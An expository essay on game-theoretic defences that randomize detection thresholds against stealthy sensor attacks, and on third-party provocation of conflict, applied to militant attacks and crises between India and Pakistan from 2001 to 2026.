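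No threshold helps if the adversary controls every sensor and every device that acts on the plant. As Urbina and colleagues point out, such an adversary can make the readings match the predictions while the real plant does something else, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the attack. Against a less powerful adversary, the defender still has to choose between frequent false alarms and greater undetected damage. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) proposes easing that choice by switching thresholds at random.

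## Industrial alarms whose threshold is drawn at random

Umsonst and colleagues analyse a game in which the defender draws a threshold from a fixed list for each period. The adversary may know the list, the odds of each threshold, the plant's equations and the defender's costs, but it must choose its attack without knowing which threshold is in force.

The adversary gains the value of the attack if it stays below the threshold, and nothing if it sets off the alarm. The defender loses whatever the adversary gains, plus the losses from false alarms, which are higher when the threshold is low. The detector only monitors the plant, so changing its threshold doesn't disturb production. Reconfiguring a large plant can still be expensive, so the researchers expect operators to change the threshold rarely, for example between batches of a product.

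### A draw between two thresholds

Suppose a defender can choose between a low alarm threshold and a high one. It loses 3 per period to false alarms under the low threshold and 1 under the high one. The largest attack that can go undetected gains the adversary 4 under the low threshold and 10 under the high one. If the adversary knows that the threshold is always low, it launches the attack that gains it 4, and the defender's total loss is 3 + 4 = 7. If it knows that the threshold is always high, the total is 1 + 10 = 11.

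If the defender draws the low threshold with probability 0.6, the small attack still always escapes and gains 4. The large attack escapes only when the defender draws the high threshold, so it gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. False alarms add an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 to the defender's loss, for a total of 6.2 whichever attack the adversary chooses.

| Defender's rule | False alarms | Adversary's gain | Total cost |
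|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, known | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| High threshold, known | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Low with probability 0.6, draw secret | 2.2 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Low with probability 0.6, adversary learns each draw | 2.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

The adversary gains as much as it did against the known low threshold, so the whole saving of 0.8 comes from fewer false alarms. The size of the saving depends on the odds the defender chooses. If the defender draws the low threshold only half the time, the large attack gains 5 on average and the total is 7 again. If it does so 70% of the time, the extra false alarms raise the total to 6.4.

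A random threshold doesn't stop salami tactics. An adversary that launches the small attack every period never sets off an alarm and gains 40 in ten periods. The lowest threshold the defender ever draws therefore determines how large a safe slice can be. The defender still needs something else, such as a cumulative detector, to limit the number of slices.

### When randomizing is worthwhile

Umsonst and colleagues proved that a random draw has a place in the defender's best strategy exactly when

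extra false alarm cost of the second-highest threshold ≤ average gain from the largest attack that escapes the highest threshold.

The extra cost is the increase over the cost of the highest threshold, which in the example is 3 − 1 = 2, well below 10. But the gain from an attack has to be averaged over all periods, including those without one. If an attack occurs in only one period out of ten, the large attack gains 1 per period on average, and the defender should always use the high threshold. That costs 1 + 1 = 2 per period, while drawing the low threshold 60% of the time would cost 2.2 + 0.4 = 2.6. In this example, randomizing starts to help once attacks occur in more than one period out of five.

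When the defender knows what the adversary wants, the best odds have a simple formula. Let G(i) be the most an attack can gain while staying below threshold i, and let k be the lowest threshold worth using. The defender draws the highest threshold, m, with probability G(k)/G(m), and draws each of the others from k upwards with probability

G(k)/G(i) − G(k)/G(i + 1).

In the example, the low threshold is drawn with probability 4/4 − 4/10 = 0.6. With these odds, every attack of size k or larger gains G(k) on average, so the adversary gains nothing from a larger attack.

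This formula doesn't include the cost of false alarms, so if false alarms under the low threshold cost 5 instead of 3, the defender should still draw the low threshold 60% of the time. The cost of false alarms and the chance that an adversary is present affect only which thresholds are worth using at all.

### Four water tanks

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation of four connected water tanks, with a reading every half second. The defender had six thresholds. The first would produce a false alarm every 10 readings on average, the second every 100, and so on up to every million. Each attack lasted 1,000 readings, a little over eight minutes, and aimed to push the water level in one tank as far as possible from normal. The defender didn't know which tank the attacker would choose.

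| Average readings between false alarms | Chance of drawing it, all tanks equally likely targets | Chance of drawing it, tanks 1 and 2 much likelier targets | Chance that a known adversary picks the largest attack that escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.475 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.486 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.0002 |

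When all four tanks were equally likely targets, the best odds of drawing each threshold were the same whether the defender expected an attack for certain or only 40% of the time. These odds limit the adversary to half of what it could gain under the highest threshold. A known fixed threshold at the third level would limit it equally, but would cause a false alarm about every 8 minutes instead of about every 31.

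Attacks on tanks 1 and 2 did more harm than attacks on the other tanks. When the defender thought these two were the most likely targets, it also drew the second threshold a third of the time and accepted more false alarms.

The last column of the table describes an adversary whose aim the defender knows. The defender does best against this adversary by drawing the threshold with the probabilities in the third column, and the adversary chooses one of the two smallest attacks in use 96% of the time. These probabilities imply that the defender would lose about 844 per period, in the simulation's units, with the best fixed threshold that the adversary knows, and about 685 with the random draw, which is 19% less. The random draw reduces the adversary's gain by a third but raises losses from false alarms from 43 to 152. Here, unlike in the two-threshold example, the defender accepts more false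 alarms to reduce the harm. The researchers chose the list of thresholds and the loss assigned to false alarms for illustration, so the reduction in a real plant might be much larger or smaller.

### When a detected adversary keeps its gains

Umsonst and colleagues assume that a detected adversary gains nothing, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption that mostly favours the defender. If a detected large attack still gained 2 in the two-threshold example, the defender would have to draw the low threshold 75% of the time, and its cost would rise to 6.5. If the detected attack gained 4, randomizing would not lower the defender's cost, and the defender should always use the low threshold.

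*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies adversaries who keep their gains but incur a penalty if the defender detects them. For example, the owner of a malicious phone app may earn money before the app store removes it, and the penalty is the loss of future income. The model does not fit spam, because a blocked message earns the sender nothing.

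Usually, no single threshold is stable in this game. If a defender flags anyone who accesses a valuable server more than 30 times, the adversary stops at 30 and the rule catches only honest users. The defender can lower the limit, but the adversary will then move below the new one. If the defender instead drops the rule to avoid false alarms, the adversary accesses the server as often as possible, which makes the rule worthwhile again. Each side would exploit any fixed choice by the other, so both randomize.

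The adversary will spread its choices over several attacks only if they are all equally good for it. This means that

reward − penalty × chance of detection

must be the same for every attack it uses, so the chance of detection has to rise with the reward. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the adversary's reward. It should therefore rank behaviour by how much an adversary would gain from it, which may differ from how unusual it looks.

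In one of their examples, a user can access a target up to 100 times. An adversary gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, so each additional access has to raise the chance of detection by 1/120 to offset the gain. One user in five is an adversary, honest users average 20 accesses, and the defender loses 140 from each false alarm. With these figures, their formulas give a random threshold that never flags 23 accesses or fewer, flags 24 with probability 1/120, and flags 100 with probability 77/120, or 64%. The adversary therefore nets 23 on average from any number of accesses from 23 to 100. If the defender had to use a known fixed threshold, its best choice would be to flag 32 accesses or more, and the adversary would make 31 without any risk.

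The adversary does best by imitating the honest users whose behaviour would reward it most. In this example, 800 of the 1,000 users are honest, and about 35 of those make exactly 25 accesses. Flagging them loses the defender 35 × 140 = 4,900, and each adversary it catches saves it 120, so the two balance when about 41 adversaries also make 25 accesses. The defender would always flag that number if more adversaries chose it and never flag it if fewer did, which would lead more adversaries to choose it. The same ratio of adversaries to honest users applies at every level above 23, so the adversaries' choices follow the upper end of the honest users' distribution.

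In this example, the random threshold catches only about 2% of adversaries and flags about 0.45% of honest users. The fixed threshold of 32 would flag about 0.3% of honest users and no adversaries who knew about it. A defender who judged the random threshold by the number of adversaries it caught would probably abandon it, even though it cuts the adversary's net gain from 31 to 23. The threat of detection keeps most adversaries close to the normal range.

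These odds minimize the greatest loss that any attack could cause, so they also limit the defender's average loss if the adversary doesn't behave as the theory predicts. But if each access is worth far more to the adversary than the penalty, the adversary makes as many accesses as it can and accepts that it will be detected.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the case for randomizing to decision rules of any form. The best random mixture of rules can't be worse than the best single rule, because the defender can give one rule a probability of 1. They prove that a mixture is strictly better if every rule leads to some errors when used alone and two of the best rules require different kinds of cheating. For example, a bank might have two equally accurate ways to score loan applicants, one based on savings and one on employment. If the bank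 chose between them at random with equal probability, an applicant who could afford to fake only one would get the loan half the time, and might decide that faking isn't worth the money.

### Keeping the draw secret

Randomizing the threshold hurts the defender if the adversary learns the draw before attacking. In the two-threshold example, the adversary would then launch the small attack under the low threshold and the large one under the high threshold, and the defender's loss would be 8.6, compared with 7 if the threshold were fixed at the low value. If the adversary learns the draw only some of the time, randomizing is still better than the fixed low threshold as long as this happens in less than a third of periods.

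Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, reach a similar conclusion about where to place sensors. If the adversary sees the actual placement before choosing a route, a random placement can't do better than the best fixed one. But they proved that a defender who publicly commits to a set of odds does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose at the same time. This assumes that an adversary with several equally good attacks chooses the one that suits the defender best. In the two-threshold example, the defender can ensure this by drawing the low threshold 61% of the time instead of 60%, which makes the small attack slightly better for the adversary and raises the defender's cost only from 6.2 to 6.22.

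Theorists who study random decision rules therefore have to specify whether people know which rule was drawn when they respond. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses a separate model for each case.

Operators can make the next threshold predictable by following a pattern. If the defender in the example alternated between its thresholds, an adversary that noticed would gain 4 and 10 in turn, and the defender's average cost would be 9. Umsonst and colleagues avoid this by making each draw independent of the earlier ones, but they warn that an adversary could gain more if it observed the switching pattern before attacking.

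False alarms can also reveal the threshold to an adversary that can hear them or read the operators' log, although the researchers point out that it can't infer the threshold from the sensor readings. In the four-tank simulation, the second threshold caused a false alarm every 100 readings on average. The chance of 500 readings without an alarm is then less than 1%, so after about four minutes without one, the adversary could be nearly certain that a higher threshold was in force. If that threshold stayed in force long enough, the adversary could then launch a larger attack.

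An experiment by Dritsoula and colleagues shows that a secret detection measure may become much less useful once the adversary discovers it. In a simulated computer network, the defender at first looked only at how often a user accessed a valuable server. It did better when it secretly began to check the user's failed connections as well. After the adversary found out and adapted, the defender lost most of that benefit, but it still did better than with one measure.

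### Attacks that last longer than one draw

In the game of Umsonst and colleagues, the adversary finishes its attack before the next draw, but a longer attack would have to escape several thresholds. In the two-threshold example, a large attack that continues for three periods escapes detection with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. If the adversary gains 30 by escaping all three times and nothing otherwise, the large attack gains 1.92 on average, while three small attacks gain 12 for certain. Frequent draws therefore help the defender against damage that takes time to build up.

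Random thresholds can help an adversary who needs to succeed only once. Suppose one large attack is enough to burst a tank, and the adversary can try again after each alarm. If each attempt has a 0.6 probability of being detected, the probability that at least one of three goes undetected is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The defender therefore has to use the first alarm to shut the adversary out, for example by replacing the sensor or closing the network connection.

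Even a defender that can do this is vulnerable in the last period. An adversary that plans to leave after three periods can launch small attacks in the first two and a large one in the third. By then it has no future gains to lose, so this plan gains 4 + 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 12 on average, the same as three small attacks.

Some adversaries advance gradually instead. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) describes an intruder that moves through a computer network towards a critical asset while the defender is inactive. The defender disrupts the intruder's progress at random times, and loses if the intruder reaches the asset. In such a contest, the defender has to consider both how far the intruder has come and how likely it is to escape the next check.

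### Acting on a low draw

The defender has a reason to ignore some of its draws. If the adversary always launches the small attack, the low threshold costs 7 and the high one 5, so an operator who draws the low threshold can save 2 by quietly using the high one. If operators did this on half of their low draws, they would use the low threshold in only 30% of periods. An adversary that noticed could gain 7 on average from the large attack, and the defender's cost would rise to 8.6.

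In equilibrium the adversary removes this temptation by launching the large attack in one period out of five. The defender's average cost is then 6.2 under either threshold, so it has no reason to cheat. But a cautious adversary may never launch the large attack, and the operators will then see the low threshold produce only false alarms.

Software largely solves this problem in a factory, because it can apply each draw without human approval. The operator could also give an auditor a sealed list of future draws, which the auditor would later compare with the thresholds used.

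Credibility is much harder to achieve when responding to an encroachment would harm the defender more than letting it pass. The defender will then want to ignore any draw that requires a response, and an adversary that understands this will ignore the published odds. A government would face this problem if it promised to go to war on the result of a random draw.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state may not be believed when it threatens to start a ruinous war on purpose. But it can credibly take steps that create some risk of war, because accidents, misunderstandings or local commanders' decisions could start one without its leaders choosing to. Stationing soldiers at a disputed border, for example, makes a small clash more likely to spread. The adversary has to consider this risk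 even if it is sure that the other government would rather back down.

Schelling also discussed deliberate lotteries as a way to make a threat smaller. A state can't start part of a war, but it can threaten a 10% risk of war, which may deter a minor encroachment that wouldn't justify certain war.

With a deliberate draw, the defender can set the odds precisely but may refuse to act on the result. A risk that nobody fully controls removes that decision, but the defender can't set the odds at 0.6 or be sure that the danger ends when the adversary stops. War may start even if the adversary has done nothing. An industrial defender can accept false alarms more easily because they usually lead only to an inspection.

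### Chance and the innocent

A random threshold can lead to different outcomes for people who behave the same way. In the example with 100 possible accesses, an honest user who makes 40 accesses has a 17/120, or 14%, chance of a flag each time. If two users each make 40 accesses on the same day, the defender might suspend one and not the other.

One defence of this is that both users faced the same risk beforehand. Customs officers search some travellers at random, and many people consider that fairer than letting officers choose whom to search. Randomizing can also reduce the total number of false alarms, as it did in the two-threshold example. An innocent agent that doesn't know in advance how its behaviour will look may reasonably prefer a random threshold to a fixed low one.

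This argument is more convincing for inspections than for punishments. A short search imposes a similar small burden on everyone searched and can clear an innocent person. Someone who loses an account or a job because of an unlucky draw can object that others did the same thing without consequences, and that the draw gave the defender no evidence of their guilt. A defender can meet part of this objection by using the random threshold only to decide whom to investigate, and requiring better evidence before punishing anyone.

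Repeated draws also burden some honest users more than others. Those who make 23 or fewer accesses a day are never at risk, but someone whose work requires 40 has about a 95% chance of at least one flag in 20 working days. Publishing the lowest threshold would at least tell people what is always safe, and it would do little to help an adversary who already knows the list. People with unusual but legitimate work would still need a way to explain it.

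A third party can also exploit the repeated draws. If it stages a signal that makes an innocent agent appear to be launching the large attack from the two-threshold example, the alarm goes off 60% of the time. Repeating the signal in three separate periods raises the chance of at least one alarm to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. A failed signal does the third party little harm, because the defender is watching the innocent agent. The third party can therefore keep trying until it gets the low draw that an adversary acting on its own behalf would want to avoid.

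## Militant attacks between India and Pakistan: a third party provokes two opponents

Cold War strategists worried that a third party might provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other. Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, called this a catalytic war in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In one of his examples, India is losing a war against China and tries to induce the United States to attack China and the Soviet Union. Kobe (1962) devoted a journal article, *A theory of catalytic war*, to the subject.

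The closest thing to a real case is the series of crises between India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and both claim Kashmir. Militants have repeatedly attacked Indian targets, and each time the two governments have disagreed about who was responsible. India says that Pakistan's army and its intelligence agency, the ISI, sponsor the militants. Pakistan denies this and accuses India of sponsoring attacks in Pakistan, such as the hijacking of a train in Balochistan in March 2025.

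If Pakistan's leaders direct the attacks, Pakistan is an adversary using small encroachments. If the militants act on their own, they are a third party provoking both governments. An attack can also fit neither case exactly, because part of a state may help militants without its leaders' approval.

### Crises from 2001 to 2019

In December 2001 five gunmen attacked India's Parliament and killed nine people. India blamed two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and sent about half a million troops to the border. Pakistan condemned the attack, denied any part in it and moved its own troops to face them. The armies stayed there for ten months without going to war. In 2004 Javed Ashraf Qazi, a former head of the ISI, told Pakistan's Senate that Jaish-e-Mohammed had taken part in the attack. This supports India's account of who carried out the attack but doesn't show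 that Pakistan's government ordered it.

In November 2008 ten gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai. Pakistan at first denied any connection, then acknowledged in February 2009 that the attack had been partly planned on its soil. The evidence is stronger here than in the other cases. Indian police captured one gunman alive, and investigators recorded the attackers' calls to handlers in Pakistan. David Headley, an American who scouted the targets, testified in a Chicago court that an ISI officer had paid and directed him, though he doubted that the agency's top leaders knew. Pakistan denies that the ISI was involved. India responded with diplomacy rather than force.

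India later became more willing to strike. In 2016 it sent soldiers across the line that divides Kashmir after militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 paramilitary police in the Pulwama district. Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the attack, but the bomber came from Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed the group and bombed what it called a training camp at Balakot, which brought the two countries to the brink of war, according to Khaleej Times' *2 Indian CRPF personnel injured in terror attack in Kashmir's Kulgam district* (2026). Pakistan denied responsibility for the Pulwama attack and offered to act on any evidence India provided. It responded to India's air strike with strikes of its own, shot down an Indian aircraft and returned the pilot two days later.

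### Pahalgam and four days of fighting

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 men near Pahalgam, a resort town in Indian-administered Kashmir, after singling them out by religion. A group called The Resistance Front, which India regards as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and withdrew the claim four days later. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement on sharing the region's rivers. According to India's account, as given in *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, 2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked to know immediately who was responsible, intelligence officials traced the attackers to Pakistan, and military and political leaders decided to retaliate.

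On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. DNA's *Op Sindoor anniversary* (2026) lists the headquarters of Jaish-e-Mohammed in Bahawalpur and a Lashkar-e-Taiba base in Muridke among the targets. Pakistan said the strikes hit civilians, and it retaliated against Indian military sites. For four days the two countries attacked each other with drones and missiles. India went on to strike military facilities at Chaklala, Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan, according to Republic World's *An Operation That Redefined India's Security Doctrine* (2026). Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths, and India reported at least 16. The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026) reported that India later inscribed the names of six of its military dead on a national memorial.

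The fighting ended on 10 May with an understanding between senior officers of the two sides. India says Pakistan's head of military operations called to ask for it. President Trump, who announced the ceasefire, said the United States had mediated. Pakistan thanked him, but India denies that anyone mediated.

On the same day, Indian officials told reporters that India would treat any future act of terrorism as an act of war. Modi was less exact in a speech two days later, saying that India would respond to terrorism on its own terms and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them.

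Taken literally, the declaration lowered India's thresholds for both harm and evidence. If any attack is an act of war, even a small one does enough harm to justify a military response. India also needs less evidence about who gave the order if it doesn't distinguish between the militants and their alleged sponsor.

### Who directed the Pahalgam attack?

The Indian government holds Pakistan responsible. On the first anniversary of the strikes, its foreign ministry said that Pakistan had long used cross-border terrorism as an instrument of policy, according to Hindustan Times' *India warns Pak on Op Sindoor anniversary, says ‘right to defend’ absolute* (2026). In July 2025 Indian forces killed three men whom the government identified as the gunmen. The government said tests matched their rifles to the attack and documents showed the men were Pakistani. Pakistan's government denied involvement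 and, four days after the attack, offered to take part in a neutral investigation, but India did not accept the offer.

There is little outside evidence. The United States listed The Resistance Front as a terrorist organization in July 2025 and called it a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba. A United Nations monitoring team noted that the group had claimed the attack twice and published a photograph of the site before withdrawing the claim. The team also reported that one government said the attack could not have happened without support from Lashkar-e-Taiba, while another said Lashkar-e-Taiba no longer existed.

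This makes it likely that The Resistance Front was involved and plausible that Lashkar-e-Taiba helped. Their involvement would not establish whether anyone in Pakistan's government or army ordered the attack, approved it or knew about it, and no public evidence comparable to Headley's testimony has done so.

### Does the declared trigger bind India?

Six months after the ceasefire, on 10 November 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed at least 13 people. India's cabinet called it a terrorist attack. Investigators linked it to a cell that included doctors from Kashmir and had ties to Jaish-e-Mohammed. India made arrests but did not strike Pakistan.

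The attacks of 2026 were smaller. *India* (Kakkar, 2026) lists four attacks on security forces in Jammu and Kashmir up to 22 November. In January, militants ambushed a search team in Kishtwar district, killing one soldier and injuring eight. In July, a gunman killed a policeman in Anantnag. An attack on migrant workers in Kulgam at the end of that month brought the number of deaths to three in ten days, according to *3 dead in 10 days* (Hindustan Times, 2026). On 11 November, gunmen wounded three paramilitary police at a checkpoint in Kulgam. The next day, searchers found the bodies of two missing police officers in a Kishtwar forest, along with shells of Pakistani-made armour-piercing ammunition.

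India responded to the November attacks with manhunts inside Kashmir. Its forces killed the two suspects in the checkpoint shooting within a week and offered a reward of 3 million rupees for information on three suspects in the Kishtwar killings. Kakkar mentions no strike across the border after any of the four attacks.

| Attack | People killed | India's main response |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2001 | 9 | Ten-month mobilization |
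| Mumbai, 2008 | 166 | Diplomacy |
| Uri, 2016 | 19 | Raids across the line in Kashmir after 11 days |
| Pulwama, 2019 | at least 40 | Air strike after 12 days |
| Pahalgam, 2025 | 26 | Four days of strikes, starting after 15 days |
| Delhi, 2025 | at least 13 | Arrests |
| Jammu and Kashmir, 2026 | 6, in several attacks | Manhunts |

The declaration has therefore not committed India to answering every attack with war. Indian leaders still repeat the threat. The New Indian Express' *Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response* (2026) reported that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, promised an even stronger response in October 2026 to any future attack from Pakistan. But India can still decide that an attack came from somewhere else. In Delhi the suspects were Indian citizens, and in Kishtwar the police case at first named only unknown terrorists.

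Outsiders can also estimate the real threshold from what India has done. Since 2016, India has used force across the border after attacks that killed 19 or more people, but not after those that killed fewer. A militant leader might conclude that killing one or two people at a time is safe, whatever India announces. But seven cases are too few to establish an exact threshold, and the evidence about the attackers varied along with the death toll.

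The trigger may still have deterred large attacks. The security forces lost four people in 2026, compared with 16 in the same period of 2025, and according to Kakkar this was the first single-digit total since 1989. But the number had been falling for years before the declaration, from 56 in 2020 to 45 in 2021 and 30 in 2022. Kakkar attributes the fall in local recruitment to arrests and the seizure of property. According to police figures in ETV Bharat's *Jammu Kashmir Recorded 4 Terror-related Deaths In November, Including Top LeT Terrorist* (2026), 25 of the 32 people who died in the region's violence in 2026 were militants, so the groups may have been too weak to attempt anything larger.

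### How a provocation works when everyone knows who did it

The planted clues discussed earlier work by making an innocent agent look guilty. Baliga and Sjöström showed in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* that a third party can start a conflict even if both sides know it acted alone.

In their model the leaders of two countries, A and B, each choose a hawkish action, such as moving troops to the border, or a dovish one. If both are dovish, each gets 0. A leader who is hawkish pays a cost c and gains μ if the other is dovish. A dovish leader who faces a hawkish one loses d. If p is the probability that the other leader is hawkish, the net benefit of being hawkish is

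μ − c + (d − μ)p.

Each leader knows how much they would lose by being hawkish, but not how much the other would. A leader who would lose very little is hawkish whatever the other does, one who would lose a great deal is always dovish, and a moderate in between wants to match the other.

Suppose μ is 10, d is 85 and each cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 95. A leader who expects the other leader to be hawkish half the time should be hawkish if their own cost is at most 10 + 75 × 0.5 = 47.5. Half of all leaders have costs that low, so the expectation is correct. Both leaders are dovish a quarter of the time.

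Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. The extremist knows A's cost and can send a public message before the leaders choose. They treat a terrorist attack as such a message. To keep the analysis simple, they assume the message itself does no harm and changes nobody's payoffs.

The extremist gains nothing by provoking B if A will be hawkish anyway, because the provocation only makes B more hawkish. It also gains nothing if A's cost is so high that A will stay dovish regardless. It therefore stages a provocation only when A is a moderate whom the provocation will turn hawkish. With the numbers above, that is when A's cost is between about 64.2 and 77.1.

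The rest follows in three steps:

1. B sees the provocation and infers that A is in this range and about to turn hawkish. B therefore chooses to be hawkish unless B's cost is above 85, which makes the probability about 89%.
2. A knows that B will reason this way. If A's cost is 70, the net benefit of being hawkish is 10 − 70 + 75 × 0.89, or about 7.
3. A therefore turns hawkish, which confirms what B expected.

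Without the provocation, the same A would expect B to be hawkish about 72% of the time. The net benefit would be about −6, and A would stay dovish.

In Baliga and Sjöström's account, everyone knows who attacked. They note that after the Mumbai attack, Indian officials distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from the ISI. In the model, this knowledge doesn't prevent escalation, because B is responding to what it expects A to do next rather than to anything A has already done.

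### When the extremist stays quiet

The absence of a provocation is also bad news for B, who can infer that A is not one of the moderates whom the extremist would have provoked into acting hawkishly. A is then either already hawkish or firmly dovish, and with these numbers A is much more likely to be hawkish. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue.

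| Situation | A is hawkish | B is hawkish | Both are dovish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extremist exists | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Extremist exists but does not provoke | 78% | 72% | 6% |
| Extremist provokes | 100% | 89% | 0% |

In this example, the extremist's existence reduces the overall chance of peace from 25% to about 5%, and most of that reduction comes from cases where the extremist does nothing. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist, even if A shares its aims.

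Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) applies this to the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held territory. No terrorist attack preceded the war, and Baliga suggests that the ISI saw no need to provoke India because it knew the army was about to act. If so, the calm should not have reassured India. This explanation assumes that the ISI controls when the militants attack, which Baliga and Sjöström state as fact and Pakistan denies.

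The effect is weaker if the leaders think the extremist may not know A's intentions, because its silence then reveals less. A second extremist, in country B, can also make peace more likely. If that extremist stays quiet, A learns that B is not one of the moderates who could be tipped, and an A with a fairly high cost becomes harder to frighten.

### When provocation fails

All this holds only if d is larger than μ, which makes each leader want to match the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements. If μ is larger than d, the actions are strategic substitutes, and a leader who expects aggression backs down.

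If the numbers are swapped, so that μ is 85 and d is 10, a leader A whose cost is 50 has a net benefit of 35 − 75p from being hawkish. A provocation that raises the probability that B is hawkish from 40% to 60% reduces this benefit from 5 to −10, so A becomes dovish. The extremist wants the opposite, so it never provokes.

A pacifist can influence leaders in this situation by holding a peace rally in A's country. The rally signals that A will back down, which makes B more aggressive and persuades A to give way. This helps B and hurts A, but Baliga and Sjöström could not say whether it makes peace more likely overall.

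India and Pakistan have sometimes matched each other's escalation. Both mobilized in 2001, and both escalated for several days in May 2025. In 2008, India held back. The model allows for a little doubt about which kind of game the leaders are playing, but provocation stops working if B is likely enough to back down when A turns hawkish.

Pahalgam is a difficult case for the theory, which predicts provocations when Pakistan's leaders are moderates. Baliga and Sjöström point out that President Zardari wanted better relations with India in 2008. But six days before the Pahalgam attack, Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called Kashmir the country's "jugular vein" in a speech. Munir may have been less hawkish than he sounded, or the attackers may not have been trying to start a war. The second explanation fits the Resistance Front's first statement, which complained about outsiders settling in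 Kashmir.

### A laboratory test

*Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017) tested the model with 200 participants at a university in Mexico City. The payoffs were those in the example above, with 95 points added to each so that nobody could lose points. The researchers called the actions A and B instead of hawkish and dovish. In each round, the computer matched participants at random and assigned them roles.

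Some participants began with the two-player game. Others began with a version that added a third player, who saw player 1's cost and then publicly recommended one of the two actions. Everyone knew whether this third player was a provocateur, who earned most when player 1 was hawkish and player 2 dovish, or a peacemaker, who earned most when both were dovish. After 12 paid rounds, each group switched to a different version of the game.

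The provocateurs did not behave as the theory predicts. A strategic provocateur would recommend the hawkish action only when player 1's cost was in the middle range. That range covers about 14% of possible costs, and Evdokimov and Garfagnini report that the theory predicts about 11% hawkish messages in their experiment. The provocateurs recommended the hawkish action 49.5% of the time, with no significant relation to player 1's cost. The other players could therefore learn nothing from the messages, and rational players should have ignored them.

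The players responded anyway. The table shows how often they chose the hawkish action in the first half of the experiment, adjusted for differences in cost.

| Third party | After a hawkish message | After a dovish message |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateur | 46.1% | 23.2% |
| Peacemaker | 57.3% | 15.0% |
| None (no message) | 35.9% | 35.9% |

The 57.3% figure is uncertain because peacemakers sent only 15 hawkish messages out of 168. The response to provocateurs is better supported, since it persisted among participants who had already played the two-player game. They chose the hawkish action 49.0% of the time after a provocateur's hawkish message and 36.9% after a dovish one. Peacemakers' messages no longer affected these participants' choices.

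The researchers explain the result with Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If a public message mentions the hawkish action, each player may suspect that the other will take it, and a moderate who suspects this wants to take it too. This reasoning is simpler than the reasoning in the model and perhaps more worrying, since a provocateur could exploit it without knowing anything about either leader.

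Adding a provocateur did not increase hawkish play on average. The rate was 33.8% with a provocateur and 36.4% in the two-player game, because the dovish half of the messages offset the hawkish half. Militants who only attack would not produce that offset. The players were students playing for about $14, with no voters to answer to and no deaths to avenge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real crisis.

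### Making provocation harder

The two leaders could solve this problem by both ignoring provocations, and the basic model always has an equilibrium in which they do. But neither leader can move to it alone. An appeal for calm doesn't reveal the speaker's intentions, because each leader wants the other to be dovish regardless of their own plans.

Domestic politics can remove this option. Baliga and Sjöström suppose that B's leader gains popularity worth R by being hawkish after a provocation. They prove that if R is greater than d − μ, the only equilibrium is the one in which provocation works. In the example, R would have to exceed 75, and the proof also assumes a wider range of costs than the example has. A publicly declared trigger probably increases R, because a leader who has promised to treat attacks as acts of war looks weak after ignoring one. A declaration meant to deter Pakistan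 could therefore make India easier to provoke.

A joint investigation would help if the two governments disagreed about the facts. It would also make planting forged evidence riskier, since experts from both sides would examine it. After militants attacked an Indian air base at Pathankot in 2016, India let Pakistani investigators visit the site. Pakistani media then reported that the team thought India had staged the attack, and Pakistan never hosted Indian investigators in return. If Pakistan did sponsor an attack, a joint investigation would make doing so safer by giving it time, a look at India's evidence and a chance to block the findings. An investigation would also achieve little against the kind of provocation in the model, where everyone already knows the truth.

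Direct lines between the two militaries are easier to arrange, and the two sides used theirs to end the fighting in May 2025. In earlier work without an extremist, Baliga and Sjöström found that two leaders could reduce the risk of conflict by exchanging messages, even though both had reasons to bluff. But a third party can also use a call to provoke the two sides. During the Mumbai attack in November 2008, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened President Zardari with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The militaries therefore need a reliable way to identify who is calling. A direct line also weakens deterrence somewhat if a government that sponsored an attack can use it to persuade the other side not to retaliate. India has moved away from wider talks since 2025, as Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) describes.

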